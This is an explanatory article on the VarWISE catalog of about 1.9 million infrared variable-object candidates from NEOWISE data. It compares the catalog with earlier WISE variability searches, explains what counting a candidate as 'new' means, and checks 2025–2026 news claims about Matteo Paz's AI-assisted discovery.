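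The most direct way to confirm that an object varies is to see the same change with another telescope. *V7995 Sgr* (2026) describes a young star that the WISE Transients Project had noticed because it kept getting brighter. By March 2024, when its NEOWISE data end, it was at least 2.7 times as bright in W1 as before. Visible-light telescopes recorded a distinct outburst that began around July. NEOWISE had caught the early stages of an event that other telescopes could then follow. Astronomers can use existing data to make the same kind of comparison for VarWISE candidates that ground-based surveys can see.

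Astronomers usually need a spectrum to establish what type of variable an object is. An earlier WISE catalog listed the young star PR Orionis as an irregular variable, based on data that ended in December 2020. According to *The FU Ori outburst of PR Ori B* (2026), astronomers took a spectrum to find out why the star flickered. The spectrum resembled that of an FU Orionis outburst, in which a young star suddenly draws in far more gas than usual and stays bright for years. Later NEOWISE and Gaia data confirmed the outburst. The catalog's label fit its data, which ended before the main rise in brightness.

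Upadhyayula, Stern and colleagues (2026) began with 600,000 probable active galaxies and reported on two in *Extreme AGN Variability in WISE*. They first kept the 99,634 with enough good data and ranked them by how much their infrared color changed. They then checked the light curves of the top candidates by eye and concentrated on those they could observe from Palomar Observatory in California. Of the two galaxies reported, one brightened by about 1.5 magnitudes and the other by about 2, or factors of roughly 4 and 6.

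The team used spectra to measure the distances to both galaxies, which it needed to calculate how much energy the flares had released. The spectra also showed hydrogen emission that was still broadened several years after each flare had peaked. After considering supernovae and other explanations, Upadhyayula and colleagues suggest that a black hole most likely tore a star apart in each galaxy, though this is not certain. One of the flares hardly appeared in visible light, so a search with optical telescopes would probably have missed it.

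Spectra take a lot of telescope time, so astronomers usually obtain them for only a few candidates. *Using 3.4-μm Variability towards White Dwarfs* (2024) lists 104 white dwarfs that vary in the infrared, 84 of them new. It reports spectra of seven new candidates, about one in 15 of all those listed, and confirms at least one as the remains of a planetary system. Follow-up at the same rate would require about 15,000 spectra for the 228,000 new objects in the Pure Catalog.

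Dust also makes many of the most interesting candidates too faint for spectrographs on the ground. *SPHEREx as a frontier for infrared transients* (2026) uses spectra from SPHEREx, a newly launched space telescope, to classify outbursts of young stars and novae within the Milky Way that are hard to study from the ground. The telescope's detectors sit behind filters that pass different infrared wavelengths at different positions, so repeated exposures build up a spectrum of each source. The same approach could determine the types of VarWISE's brighter dusty candidates without a separate observing request for each one.

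## Earlier searches of the same sky, and what "new" means

The 1.5 million in the news reports comes from a simple subtraction. Paz and colleagues looked up their 1,918,082 candidates in SIMBAD and found that it already lists 344,720 of them as some kind of variable object. The other 1,573,362 are the ones they call new. The same subtraction works for the stricter Pure Catalog:

| | Candidates | Variable in SIMBAD | Not variable in SIMBAD |
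|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Catalog | 1,918,082 | 344,720 | 1,573,362 |
| Pure Catalog | 457,080 | 229,365 | 227,715 |
| Extended but not Pure | 1,461,002 | 115,355 | 1,345,647 |

About 86 percent of the new candidates are in the last row, outside the high-confidence list.

"New" here means only that SIMBAD has no record of the object as a variable. Many of these objects were already in other catalogs as ordinary points of light, and VarWISE includes their brightnesses from AllWISE, 2MASS and Gaia. How many of them are newly identified as variables depends on how complete SIMBAD is.

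### What SIMBAD leaves out

SIMBAD collects information about individual objects from scientific articles. Loup, Oberto and colleagues warn in *What Is SIMBAD, and What Is It Not?* that it "should not be used as a catalogue". Its staff usually don't enter long lists of survey sources that nobody has studied individually. Those lists go into VizieR, a companion database of published tables, and the SIMBAD team recommends using the two together.

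SIMBAD once took in whole surveys, such as the one by the infrared satellite IRAS. It stopped because the number of objects was growing too fast and astronomers study only a small percentage of each survey in detail, according to *Catalogues*, a help page from CDS, the Strasbourg data center that runs the database. In 2022 CDS matched about 7 million objects already in SIMBAD to Gaia's third data release. The match added Gaia's measurements to those entries but did not bring in all of Gaia's variable stars.

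A conference poster by Oberto, a member of the SIMBAD team, lists three reasons an object may be missing from the database: nobody has studied it, the staff have not yet processed the paper that describes it, or they gave that paper a low priority. The poster advises anyone who finds nothing at a position to try VizieR next. Paz and colleagues took their Gaia magnitudes from VizieR, but they describe only a SIMBAD query as their test of whether an object was new.

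There seems to be no published figure for the share of Gaia or Zwicky Transient Facility variables that SIMBAD includes. SIMBAD also changes every working day, according to CDS's *What is SIMBAD, and what is it not ?*, so the result of a query depends on its date. Repeating the VarWISE query each year would probably find fewer new objects each time, even with the same candidates.

The test also errs in the opposite direction, because Paz and colleagues accept many SIMBAD types as proof that an object is a known variable. These include quasars, carbon stars, spectroscopic binaries (pairs of stars identified from their spectra) and even planets. Astronomers may never have measured a change in brightness for some of these objects. Kim and colleagues found no infrared variability in about 80 percent of the spectroscopically confirmed quasars near the north ecliptic pole, mainly because those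 quasars were too faint or the WISE data too limited. Most quasars do vary, so the choice is reasonable, but it yields fewer new objects than a strict definition would.

Even if all 344,720 matches were mistaken, this second error would raise the number of new candidates by only 22 percent. SIMBAD could be missing a larger number of known variables.

### A million known variables

The VarWISE paper itself contains the best reason to suspect a large omission. Paz and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on 1,024,537 variables from earlier catalogs (910,697 for training and 113,840 for testing), which they found by matching the catalogs to what they call "our list of NEOWISE variables". That is about three times as many known variables as the SIMBAD query found in the whole Extended Catalog.

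The paper does not make clear which list this was. It could be the 40 million sources that VARnet flagged, in which case the known variables would make up only 2.6 percent of the list, and most of them could have failed the later cuts. It could also be the final list. The order of the paper favors the final list, because the matching comes after the cuts and the classification step is introduced as an attempt to classify all 1,918,082 objects that remain. But the passage on the matching also refers to "flagged" objects, the paper's word for the 40 million.

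The two readings lead to very different totals:

| If the training variables came from | Known variables among the final candidates | New candidates |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 million flagged sources | At least 344,720 | At most 1,573,362 |
| The final 1,918,082 | At least 1,024,537 | At most 893,545 |

(Both rows accept the SIMBAD matches as correct. The second also assumes that each known variable counts only once, although some are in more than one catalog, and that few matches are chance alignments.)

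On the second reading, more than half of the candidates were already known, and SIMBAD is missing at least 680,000 of them. The sentence is unclear, but that isn't evidence that the published number is wrong. The team could clarify it by saying which list it used.

Anyone else could settle it by matching the public VarWISE catalog to the same sources. In *Gaia Data Release 3*, Gavras, Rimoldini and colleagues (2022) matched variable objects from the literature to Gaia sources. Their list is a good starting point for a fuller test, which should also include the variables that Gaia found and the catalog from the Zwicky Transient Facility.

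### Starting from the AllWISE flag

Astronomers had also searched the WISE data for variables before. The AllWISE catalog gives each source a variability flag from 0 to 9 in each band. Petrosky and colleagues explain that with each step up, the estimated probability that the source is steady falls by a factor of ten. Xiaodian Chen and colleagues reported in *Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE) Catalog of Periodic Variable Stars* (2018) that about 2.7 million sources have a flag of 6 or higher. AllWISE therefore already had a longer list of likely variables than VarWISE, though the two lists come from different tests.

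The AllWISE flag is seriously limited because it relies on observations from January 2010 to February 2011, when the telescope visited most of the sky only twice. A star that takes several years to brighten would hardly have changed in that time, and one that erupted in 2016 would have looked steady. Paz and colleagues developed their own method for this reason. They do not report how many of their candidates have a high AllWISE flag, which would show how much the extra ten years of data added.

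In 2014 *Automated Classification of Periodic Variable Stars* set out plans for a WISE Variable Source Database and, as a first step, presented and tested a classifier for it. The method was to calculate features from single-exposure light curves, including the shape of the folded curve, and pass them to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. This is close to the second half of the VarWISE method.

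Chen's team made the first all-sky catalog of periodic variables from these data. It had about 100 billion rows of measurements for 0.7 billion objects, which it described as too many to search in full, so it used the AllWISE flag to decide where to look:

| Stage | Objects left |
|---|---|
| AllWISE flag of 6 or higher | 2.7 million |
| A convincing period between 0.14 and 10 days | 68,034 |
| Readings well spread over the cycle, and a stable period | 50,296 |
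| Not already known as variables | 34,769 |

The published catalog has 50,282 entries because the team later removed 14 known stars that pulsate with two periods. Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged sources reached the third stage. The others may still be real variables, because the team wanted only stars whose brightness changes repeat regularly within ten days. That requirement excluded active galaxies, most young stars, and Mira stars, whose periods are far longer.

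Chen's team also used a broader test of novelty, searching SIMBAD within 5 arcseconds of each star and adding variables from three optical surveys, Catalina, OGLE and ASAS. About 90 percent of the team's new variables lie within 20 degrees of the plane of the Milky Way, where dust hampers optical surveys. A new infrared search should find the most new variables there, so this pattern makes the count more believable.

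The team also used the comparison with Catalina to estimate what it had missed. Among Catalina's variables with suitable periods and large enough changes in brightness, the team's catalog recovered 62 percent of those brighter than visual magnitude 11, but only 26 percent of those brighter than magnitude 16. Paz and colleagues do not report a similar comparison for VarWISE, though they could make one.

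Petrosky and colleagues also started from the AllWISE flag, requiring a value of at least 6 in W1. They removed extended sources and those with artifact warnings, and kept only sources with W1 magnitudes between 8 and 15. Of the roughly 450,000 light curves they analyzed, about 56,000 were periodic, and about 42,000 of these were binaries whose stars touch or nearly touch, with periods under a day. Their search extended to shorter periods than that of Chen's team, so it found short-period binaries that Chen's team had missed.

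They tested directly for false periods by running the same period search on 20,000 artificial light curves with realistic observing times but only random noise. They then set a threshold that only one in a thousand of these curves would pass. At that rate, noise would produce about 450 false periods among 450,000 light curves, less than 1 percent of the 56,000 they found. The test doesn't cover artifacts or blended stars, but VarWISE has no published equivalent.

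Combining the AllWISE and NEOWISE measurements causes another problem. AllWISE finds each source in stacked images, then measures its brightness at that position in every exposure, while NEOWISE finds and measures sources in each exposure separately. For sources between magnitudes 14 and 15, the results can differ by about 0.1 magnitude, enough to make a steady star appear to change between 2011 and 2013. Petrosky and colleagues rejected sources with a large difference between the two. VarWISE avoids the problem by using only NEOWISE measurements.

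### Eight million variables from combined images

Kang and colleagues searched a far larger share of the sky's sources, in a paper published in November 2025, several months before the VarWISE paper. They used unTimely, a catalog made by combining all the exposures from each visit into one image and then measuring the sources. It typically covers 16 visits to each position from 2010 to 2020. *A population of mid-infrared large-amplitude variable young stellar objects from unTimely* (2024) had used it to look for young stars in a strip of the Milky Way 55 degrees long and 2 degrees wide.

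The all-sky search worked as follows:

1. Match each AllWISE source to the unTimely measurements within 3 arcseconds, and keep light curves with more than 10 readings.
2. Keep a source only if its changes in W1 and W2 have a correlation of at least 0.6.
3. Calculate 12 measures of variability, and compare each source with others of nearly the same brightness.
4. Find the largest group of similar sources, assume that these are steady, and select the sources that differ most from them.
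5. Remove sources whose apparent changes look like known errors.

The result was 8,256,042 variables in W1 and 7,147,661 in W2. The two lists share 4,294,039 objects, more than twice as many as VarWISE contains, so together they have about 11.1 million separate objects.

These numbers depend heavily on the fourth step, and the paper's description of it can't be quite right. It defines variables as the sources beyond the 99.7th percentile of all sources, but 0.3 percent of AllWISE's 748 million sources is only 2.2 million. The limit was probably the distance that contains 99.7 percent of the steady group. Kang and colleagues inspected thousands of randomly chosen light curves and say this confirmed that the sources vary, but they do not report how many were doubtful.

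Kang and colleagues' search used unTimely, which ends in 2020, although Paz and colleagues write that the search used data from the entire mission. Kang and colleagues warn that they may have missed objects that changed later. VarWISE covers about three more years. It can also include a star that was too faint for AllWISE and then erupted, while Kang's method requires an AllWISE source at the position.

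The two searches should overlap for many other objects. Most of the new objects in the Pure Catalog are long-period variables and active galaxies, which change slowly enough for the variation to show up in combined images. The VarWISE paper mentions Kang's earlier search but doesn't report a comparison between the two catalogs. An object in both would be more likely to be a real variable but less likely to be new.

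### What single exposures keep

Averaging a visit's exposures reduces the noise, which makes slow changes easier to detect. But it can hide fast changes, because if a star brightens and fades several times during a visit, its bright and faint readings largely cancel.

The table below gives the calculated size of this effect for a star whose light rises and falls in a smooth wave. The light varies by 20 percent from brightest to faintest, each exposure has an error of 5 percent, and a visit consists of 12 exposures taken 0.1 days apart. In single exposures, the star's variation is always 4 times the error.

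| Period | Largest difference between visit averages | Difference divided by the error of an average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 days | 2.7% | 1.9 |
| 1 day | 3.2% | 2.2 |
| 2 days | 10% | 7.0 |
| 5 days | 18% | 13 |
| 300 days | 20% | 14 |

For this star, combining exposures makes the variation easier to see if the period is longer than about a day and a half, but hides most of it if the period is shorter. Nearly all RR Lyrae stars and most W Ursae Majoris binaries have periods under a day, so single exposures are much better for finding them.

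VarWISE has good reason to start from single exposures, because an astronomer can average them later but can't recover the separate readings from a combined image. This approach doesn't help with sources too faint to appear in single exposures, because the table has no readings for them. Kang's list includes sources as faint as W1 magnitude 18.3, while VarWISE stops at about 16.

Both kinds of data also produce false variables, but in different ways. Single exposures often blur neighboring stars together. The unTimely software separates stars more aggressively, and sometimes splits one star into two in some visits but not in others. Part of the star's light is then assigned to the second source, so the star seems to fade. Kang and colleagues found that this rarely happens in W1 and W2 at the same time, so they required the two bands to agree.

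Kang and colleagues suggested using their catalog to choose candidates and then looking up the single exposures for details. They also noted that someone with access to the whole database could search the single exposures systematically. Paz and colleagues did this for nearly the whole sky without first choosing objects from AllWISE, which was their main advance over the earlier searches.

### The afterimage that returns every year

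Afterimages of bright stars produced a false signal that passed the usual filters in both Kang's search and Kim and colleagues' search around the ecliptic poles. An afterimage can add light to a source in the next exposure. The telescope scans each part of the sky in opposite directions on alternate visits, so the bright star comes just before the source on one visit and just after it on the next. The source therefore looks too bright on every second visit, as if it varied with a period of one year.

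Kim and colleagues detected this pattern by comparing visits different times apart. They used the structure function, SF²(t), which is the average squared difference between readings separated by a time t, minus the part due to measurement error. They rejected a source as a probable afterimage if

[SF²(1 year) + SF²(2 years)] / [SF²(0.5 years) + SF²(1.5 years)] < 0.2

in either band, unless the half-year value was too low to be meaningful. Two invented sources illustrate how the test works, ignoring measurement error:

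| Source | Magnitudes at half-year intervals | SF² at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afterimage | 14.0, 13.8, 14.0, 13.8, 14.0 | 0.04, 0, 0.04, 0 | 0 (rejected) |
| Real slow fading | 14.00, 14.05, 14.10, 14.15, 14.20 | 0.0025, 0.01, 0.0225, 0.04 | 2 (kept) |

This one test cut the north pole list from 7,644 sources to 2,764, a drop of 64 percent, and the south pole list from 48,132 to 27,581, a drop of 43 percent. The removed sources had passed every earlier test, including the removal of all readings with an artifact flag, the same filter that VarWISE uses. Correlation between W1 and W2 did not rule out afterimages, since an afterimage can brighten a source in both bands.

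These percentages don't apply directly to VarWISE. Kim and colleagues averaged the readings over 30 days and looked for weaker changes than VarWISE accepts, so faint afterimages mattered more. VarWISE also has a column that marks likely afterimages, but the team used it only to select the Pure Catalog, and the marked objects remain in the Extended Catalog. Some of the 1.57 million new candidates are therefore already marked as possibly false. The paper does not give the number, although anyone with the catalog could count them.

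Kang and colleagues used a simpler rule and excluded every source with a best period between 345 and 385 days. They acknowledge that many of these may be real variables, such as pulsating stars with periods of about a year, and plan to publish them as a separate list.

### Eighteen million positions are not eighteen million variables

The WISE Transients Project, which finds changes by subtracting images, released its list in November 2026. Its reference images use data from 2010 to 2014, and a source needs to change by more than 7 times the noise in only one visit to be listed. This makes the project better than the other searches at finding short outbursts in crowded fields, provided they last long enough to affect a visit's average.

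*Fifteen years of the variable infrared sky with the WISE Transients Project* uses artificial sources to test how well this works. Far from the plane of the Milky Way, the software recovers half of them at a W1 magnitude of about 16.9 (19.6 on the magnitude scale the paper uses). Within 10 degrees of the plane, it recovers half at about 15.9 and misses roughly a tenth of even much brighter sources.

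The project found changes at about 18.33 million positions, nearly ten times the number of VarWISE candidates. It listed about 50.45 million detections, an average of only 2.8 per position. With about 24 visits in two bands, a strong and persistent variable could have produced dozens of detections. Many positions must therefore have had only one or two detected changes, caused by a brief event, a weak variation close to the detection limit, or an error.

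Errors are common in such lists. In *Ghosts of eruptions past*, Vega, De and colleagues (2026) searched for light echoes from old supernovae in an earlier set of 11.1 million detections from the same kind of image subtraction. They trained a neural network to sort the detections into point sources, echoes, fast-moving stars and artifacts. Artifacts were the most common type, and the network recognized only 87 percent of those in its test set. The public list includes a score from a related network so that users can filter it.

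The table compares the main searches. Their totals count different things, so a larger number doesn't mean a better search.

| Search | Data | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllWISE flag | Single exposures, 2010–2011 | Sources with a flag of 6 or higher | 2.7 million |
| *Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE) Catalog of Periodic Variable Stars* | Five years of single exposures | Variables with short, stable periods | 50,296 |
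| Petrosky and colleagues | Single exposures up to the 2019 data release | Periodic variables among 450,000 flagged sources | about 56,000 |
| Kang and colleagues | Combined images, 2010–2020 | Variables in W1 | 8,256,042 |
| Paz and colleagues | Single exposures, 2013–2023 | Candidates of all types | 1,918,082 |
| Kim and colleagues | NEOWISE readings averaged over 30 days | Variables near the ecliptic poles | 30,345 |
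| *Fifteen years of the variable infrared sky with the WISE Transients Project* | Differences between combined images, 2010–2024 | Positions with at least one detected change | about 18.33 million |

### How far a candidate list can shrink

A list of candidates can shrink greatly before it becomes a finished catalog. ASAS-SN, a network of small telescopes that surveys the whole sky in visible light, began one search with 1.5 million candidates and ended with about 116,000 new variables, or 8 percent. The other candidates were not all false, since they included variables that astronomers already knew and others that the team could not classify with enough confidence.

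The closest VarWISE equivalent to those 116,000 is the 227,715 objects in the Pure Catalog that SIMBAD does not list as variables. They make up 12 percent of all VarWISE candidates, not far from ASAS-SN's share. Comparing them with the Gaia and Zwicky catalogs would probably reduce the number, but the Extended Catalog must contain some real new variables that failed the Pure criteria, and better data could add those to the count.

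## What the news reports said and what the papers show

The first wave of news coverage came in 2025, after Paz won the Regeneron prize. The March 2026 stories were part of a second wave. The paper presenting the 1.5 million new candidates came out after both.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 November 2024 | *The Astronomical Journal* publishes the VARnet paper |
| 11 March 2025 | Paz wins the Regeneron prize |
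| 11 April 2025 | Caltech publishes its account of the project, which many news reports then draw on |
| November 2025 | Kang and colleagues publish their list of about 8.3 million variables |
| February and March 2026 | The second wave of news reports |
| 18 May 2026 | The VarWISE paper appears on the preprint server arXiv |
| June 2026 | *The Astrophysical Journal Supplement Series* publishes the VarWISE paper |

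For the 14 months between the prize and the preprint, the public evidence for the 1.5 million candidates was mainly two short descriptions, one from Society for Science and one from Caltech. Neither explained that "new" meant "not listed as variable in SIMBAD", and a journalist writing in March 2026 had no paper to check. The totals hardly changed between the prize and the preprint, so the team had probably finished the main search by the time of the prize.

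It is unclear exactly when the catalog became public. Kirkpatrick told Business Insider, in the message quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, that researchers at Caltech were already using it in 2025 to study binary stars. The online record for Paz, Kirkpatrick and colleagues' *VarWISE Associations Table*, in a copy archived on 25 February 2026, gives the final totals for both catalogs and describes the data as available from IRSA. Other astronomers could therefore probably download the catalog by late February, nearly three months before they could read the paper.

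### How the story spread

RobinAge, an Indian children's newspaper, published *Young Researcher Matteo Paz Makes Massive Space Discovery Using AI* (2026) on 1 February. Reid's report followed on 13 March. The story was still circulating in September, when the space news site Space Daily published *An 18-year-old high school senior from Pasadena wrote machine-learning code* (2026).

Many of the reports share the same few sources. Kirkpatrick's remark that the table was "creeping up towards 200 billion rows" comes from Caltech and reappears in Smithsonian Magazine, BGR, Jalopnik and Space Daily. Jalopnik credits the story to another site, Futura, and Space Daily relies heavily on Smithsonian Magazine. The agreement between these outlets therefore doesn't independently confirm the figures.

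The basic facts in the reports are mostly right. The archive has about 200 billion rows, Paz wrote a program to search it, and the 1.5 million figure matches the count in the VarWISE paper. Some details were out of date by 2026. Headlines called Paz a high school student, but he was finishing his last year of high school in April 2025.

### Did NASA miss the objects?

BGR made the claim most directly, in a headline about unknown objects "That NASA Missed". The idea was already circulating in June 2025, when Paris2018's web article *‘It Was Right Under Our Noses’* (2025) appeared with a full headline about a teenager shocking NASA with "overlooked" objects. Space Daily blamed "professional astronomers" instead of NASA.

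NASA's telescope had detected all of these objects many times, most of them more than 120 times. IPAC had measured their brightness each time and put the measurements in a public table. But nobody had gone through the whole table, grouped the measurements by object and searched them for changes.

NASA also supported the search. It funded NEOWISE, and it pays Caltech to run the archive that holds the data. Paz did the project as a staff researcher with NASA funding. He acknowledges that NEO Surveyor, NASA's planned successor to NEOWISE, paid the journal's page charges for the VARnet paper. Two VarWISE authors had also worked with the data for years. Kirkpatrick is a senior scientist at IPAC, and Roc Cutri is the lead author of the official guide to the NEOWISE data. It would be more accurate to write that a NASA-funded team found the candidates in NASA's archive.

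Astronomers also knew that the archive was useful for this kind of work. *NEOWISE Final Data Release* (2024), an announcement carried by the American Astronomical Society, describes the archive as a "time-domain resource", meaning one for studying change over time, and mentions background stars and galaxies as well as asteroids. Kirkpatrick's original plan for the summer was based on the same expectation. So the result can't have been a complete surprise, although ECOticias, a Spanish environmental news site, wrote in the headline of *An American high school student used artificial intelligence to map 1.5 million* (2026) that it had "stunned scientists who thought the sky had already been searched".

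Still, there is some truth in the claim. Kirkpatrick pointed out that nobody had searched the full table this way before. Paz wrote in 2024 that there had been little progress in studying the single exposures because the database was so large. Kang and colleagues wrote that no comprehensive catalog of variable objects at these wavelengths had been available. The data had been accumulating for a decade, and NASA and everyone else had left most of this information unused.

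By the time the headlines appeared in 2026, however, Kang and colleagues had published their own catalog, so Paz's team was no longer the only one to have searched the infrared sky for variables on this scale.

### NASA's response

During the first wave of coverage, Amy Mainzer, who led NEOWISE, used more careful wording than most headlines, telling Business Insider that the "variable candidates" Paz had found would be "widely studied".

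Jared Isaacman became NASA's administrator in December 2025, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Meets New Administrator Jared Isaacman*. The Nigerian news site News Express reports in *Nasa chief offers high school student a job, jet ride* that he asked Paz to "please apply to work at NASA" and promised him a fighter jet ride as a "signing bonus". The News Express article is undated and credits another outlet, "Indian Today", so it is weaker evidence than a statement from NASA would be. But the offer is consistent with a January 2026 announcement by NASA's press secretary that Isaacman would take staff who did exceptional work up in his private jets, according to Bloomberg Government's *NASA’s Isaacman to Treat ‘Exceptional’ Staff to Private Jet Ride* (2026).

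Isaacman was praising Paz and trying to recruit him. In the remarks these reports quote, neither he nor Mainzer suggests that NASA missed anything. Isaacman's offer isn't a scientific endorsement of the catalog.

News Express also claims that astronomers are using the objects' coordinates to plan the James Webb Space Telescope's next observations. The article names no astronomer or observing program, and neither of the two scientific papers mentions such a plan.

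### What the journal had reviewed in 2024

BGR wrote that Paz had discovered over 1.5 million objects, "with his work now peer-reviewed and published in 2024". Smithsonian Magazine also referred readers to the 2024 paper for details of the breakthrough. But that paper describes the method and does not include the 1.5 million figure. Its closest figure is 1.06 million, the number of simulated light curves Paz used to train VARnet.

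Paz calls the paper a "proof of concept" for an upcoming survey of the whole sky. His trial in Orion covered about 0.06 percent of the sky. He also tested other regions but doesn't give their size. He discusses only seven detections individually.

The journal's reviewers could therefore assess VARnet's design and its results on 231 test sources, but not the final list, the later cuts or the comparison with SIMBAD, none of which are in the paper. The peer-reviewed version of the catalog paper came out in June 2026, 15 months after the prize.

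Caltech's account calls the 2024 paper an "Astrophysical Journal article", but it appeared in *The Astronomical Journal*. The later VarWISE paper appeared in *The Astrophysical Journal Supplement Series*. The journals' similar names may have added to the confusion.

### What Paz did in six weeks

BGR says Paz developed his machine-learning pipeline "in six weeks". News Express makes the stronger claim that the system flagged quasars and supernovae within six weeks.

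The 2023 summer program lasted six weeks, and by the end of it Paz had only a promising draft. Caltech adds that "there was still plenty to do". The VARnet paper, which he submitted in April 2024, still lists problems to solve before anyone could search the whole sky, including the clustering of the full table and the false outbursts caused by artifacts. The project took almost two years from the summer of 2023 to produce the totals announced with the prize, and about three to reach a journal as a finished catalog.

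The six-week account leaves out most of the work that turned a promising model into a usable catalog. Still, a high school student had a working draft after one summer, which is impressive.

### Unknown objects, black holes and supernovae

BGR's description of the 1.5 million objects as ones that "no one had ever discovered before" suggests that nobody had seen them, but many were already in catalogs as ordinary stars or galaxies. The text of the ECOticias article comes closer with "previously unrecognized variable objects", which would be accurate if it included "candidate".

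The stronger wording came from Caltech and the paper itself, not from journalists. The summary at the top of Caltech's article credits Paz with 1.5 million "previously unknown objects in space", while the article below it refers to "potential new objects". In their abstract, Paz and colleagues describe 82.02 percent of the Extended Catalog as "new" and 49.81 percent of the Pure Catalog as "new discoveries". The full paper explains what these words mean, but people reading a news story usually don't have that explanation.

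Smithsonian Magazine kept the word "potential" in its headline. Space Daily discussed the difference between 1.5 million potential objects and 1.5 million discoveries, but wrote in its subheading that Paz had unearthed "1.5 million celestial mysteries".

Several reports also list the kinds of objects as though astronomers had confirmed them. Smithsonian Magazine mentions "supernovas and black holes", and Jalopnik has "binary stars, quasars, and black holes". Society for Science names supermassive black holes, newborn stars and supernovae. The catalog gives each object a predicted type, and the predictions are much better for some types than for others:

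| Claim | Closest type in the catalog | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Black holes or quasars | Active galactic nucleus | Mostly good candidates, but NEOWISE detected light from the galaxy or from matter near the black hole, not the black hole itself |
| Newborn stars | Young stellar object | Mostly good candidates |
| Binary stars | Two types of eclipsing binary | Almost all the labels the team checked look right |
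| Supernovae | Supernova | Only 18 of the 212 labels the team checked are solid |

These results come from the team's checks of the Pure Catalog. The list of types therefore fairly describes what the team was looking for, but "supernovae" needs a strong caveat.

Society for Science also calls the list a "complete census" of variable objects. The team searched almost the whole sky, but the list is far from complete because the team's selection cuts and the crowding in the Milky Way excluded many real variables.

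### What kind of AI it was

Jalopnik correctly reported that Paz hadn't simply put the data into ChatGPT. VARnet only sorts light curves into a few broad types, and it can't answer questions or explain its classifications.

Reid credits the discovery to Paz's "own AI". This is right for VARnet, whose modified Fourier transform was Paz's idea. But VARnet is only one part of the system that produced the catalog, and many of the other parts were existing methods:

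| Step | Method | Does it learn from examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Group detections into objects | DBSCAN, published in 1996 | No |
| Flag possible variables | VARnet | Yes, from simulated light curves |
| Remove weak or doubtful cases | Cuts on confidence and brightness statistics | No, though the team set the statistical cuts using known variables |
| Find periods | A version of the method of Plavchan and colleagues | No |
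| Separate supernovae from other outbursts | Match with Gaia's lists of galaxies and quasars | No |
| Classify the continuous variables | XGBoost, published in 2016 | Yes, from known variables |

Headlines that credit AI with the result are reasonable, since the two learning programs did much of the selecting and sorting. The other programs did work that the learning programs couldn't do alone. The catalog's nine types come from steps after the program in the 2024 paper, though Space Daily describes the sorting of candidates as that program's output.

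The catalog consists mainly of strong variables because the later cuts removed much of the weak variability. Caltech, however, says the algorithms were trained to detect "minute differences" in the infrared measurements, and BGR describes subtle changes that the naked eye can't catch.

Caltech and other outlets also repeated Paz's suggestion that VARnet might be useful for stock prices or pollution data, but neither paper tests this idea. VARnet would need new training data for each use, and its success with stars doesn't show that it could predict stock prices.

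### One author, then five

Caltech's account begins by crediting Paz with the 1.5 million objects and a single-author paper, which is the one about VARnet. Smithsonian Magazine remarked that the study doesn't include its author's age, but the study's first page lists his affiliations as Pasadena High School and Caltech.

In that paper, Paz thanks Kirkpatrick for introducing him to astronomy at IPAC, guiding the project, and helping to analyze the data and collect known objects for the test set. Kirkpatrick also had the original idea of looking for variable stars in the archive, and Caltech provided the computer. Mentors who contribute this much often become co-authors, so Paz's sole authorship is good evidence that the model was mainly his work.

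The VarWISE paper has five authors: Paz, Kirkpatrick, Rajiv Uttamchandani, Troy Raen and Roc Cutri. All five list IPAC as their affiliation, and Uttamchandani also lists Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles. Paz is listed first, which in astronomy usually means he led the work, but the paper doesn't state who did which part.

Jalopnik wrote that Paz had the cooperation of other Caltech astronomers, and BGR referred to "supporting teams", but the headlines credited Paz alone. The VarWISE paper was not yet out when the stories ran in February and March 2026, so reporters could not have taken the co-authors' names from it. However, the online record for the catalog listed all five names by late February.
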